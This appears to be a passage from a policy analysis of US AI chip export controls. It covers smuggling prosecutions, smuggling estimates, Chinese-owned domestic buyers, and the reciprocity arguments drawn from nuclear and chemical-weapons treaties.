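Some diversion doesn't involve an American seller. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers and described a Taiwan-based Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

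In the EarthMade case, a register would have shown a small Californian reseller buying a very large number of servers. But the company's export papers already gave officials a lead, because it shipped the servers openly to Malaysia and Singapore. Exports there didn't need licences at the time. The false statement that mattered was about the user in Asia. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses that route more directly than a register would, by requiring licences for exports to both countries.

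Dennis values the Houston, Tampa, EarthMade and Super Micro cases at about $974 million together. The three with American buyers make up $464 million, or 48 per cent. This is a high estimate of what domestic checks could have affected, because it includes all of EarthMade's openly declared exports. A low estimate is about 1 per cent of the total, the value of Hsu's first purchase, which clearly depended on a claim that the user was American. Prosecutors say Gong's associates made the same claim about other chips, so the true share is higher.

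The figures don't measure quite the same thing either, because the Houston total includes chips that never left the country and the Tampa figure is for payments received. Prosecuted cases are also a poor sample of all smuggling. American agents can search a warehouse in New Jersey much more easily than one in Malaysia, so the domestic share of all smuggling is probably smaller than the domestic share of prosecutions.

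### How much gets through

Estimates of total chip smuggling are very uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the size of a hidden trade from public evidence. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

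Hsu's 7,000 chips would be about 5 per cent of that median. The analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that schemes of this size probably can't supply the large clusters that frontier developers need, but might supply research institutes or military users who run simulations. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users and says China has plenty of its own chips for military use.

Still, 7,000 H100s are useful to an efficient developer. In one cluster running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform the 3 × 10^24 operations that went into DeepSeek's R1 in about 12 days. Reaching 10^26 operations would take almost 14 months. Smuggling on this scale may therefore help a Chinese company make a good model without letting it match the largest American training runs.

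Demand for smuggled H200s may fall now that Chinese companies can buy some of them legally. Blackwell chips remain restricted. DeepSeek may have trained a model on Blackwell chips, according to an unnamed American official in a Reuters report cited by The Wire China.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if it can buy them through an American subsidiary and use them in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned customers of Nvidia. The US government has not accused either of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

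One of them, RiCloud AI, is based in San Jose, and its parent company is in Shenzhen. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Nvidia records RiCloud's purchases as domestic sales. This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. At eight chips per server, the lease covers 2,400 chips, as many as Hsu's second order, and these chips are considerably more powerful.

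The domestic exemption most clearly weakens the controls by letting companies with Chinese parents buy advanced chips inside the United States. BIS requires a licence to export the chips to such a company, even in a third country, but the same company can take delivery in San Jose without one. A register of buyers' ultimate owners would show officials how common these sales are, but stopping them would take a further rule. IEEPA might support one, since a Chinese parent has the kind of foreign interest that a wholly American-owned developer lacks.

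A domestic register would have added little in the case of the other company, Aivres. The company exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Those figures come from trade records, so officials already had access to information about the shipments.

The November rule may make an American address more useful to smugglers, because buyers with US headquarters can avoid its new licence requirement for countries such as Malaysia. A shell company like Hao Global, which was based in Texas, could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Malaysia, and BIS would have to check whether the headquarters and the data centre were real. A record of earlier domestic purchases would help, because a genuine cloud company would normally have made some.

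### Whether other countries expect reciprocity

The diplomatic argument comes mainly from people who want an international agreement to limit AI. In 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, in the United States as well as China. China would be unlikely to accept inspectors on those terms if American data centres were exempt.

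Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for this. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan worried that inspections under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would disadvantage their civilian nuclear industries. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the same inspectors, except those with direct national-security significance. The offer answered the commercial complaint, though it was far from full reciprocity because the United States kept its weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join.

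No government appears to have refused to cooperate with the chip controls on the grounds that American developers didn't have to report their training runs. Foreign governments have complained instead about access to technology. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) said all countries had equal rights to develop AI and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. When the AI Diffusion Rule capped chip sales to some EU members in January 2025, the European Commission said it was concerned and that Europe should be able to buy American chips without limits.

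Several governments have cooperated without any such condition. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, at some cost to their own companies. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. The United States has relied on pressure as well as persuasion. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules.

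This record is good evidence that the United States can win foreign support for chip controls without imposing duties on its own AI developers. It is weaker evidence that other countries would agree to limits on their own developers on the same terms. The Dutch government agreed to restrict what a Dutch company sold to China, but it didn't agree to let Americans inspect Dutch data centres or cap Dutch training runs.

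Malaysia has a reasonable complaint that the new rule's restriction on serving large Chinese customers appears not to apply to data centres in Texas. The policy could easily look like protection for American cloud companies. The United States could address this by applying the same restriction to data centres in the United States, without placing any duty on American developers.

Reporting by American developers would matter more in treaty negotiations, because the United States could offer to declare its own clusters and training runs on the same terms as other countries. Admitting foreign inspectors to private data centres would probably require another law. Congress passed a similar law in 1998 to let international inspectors into American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
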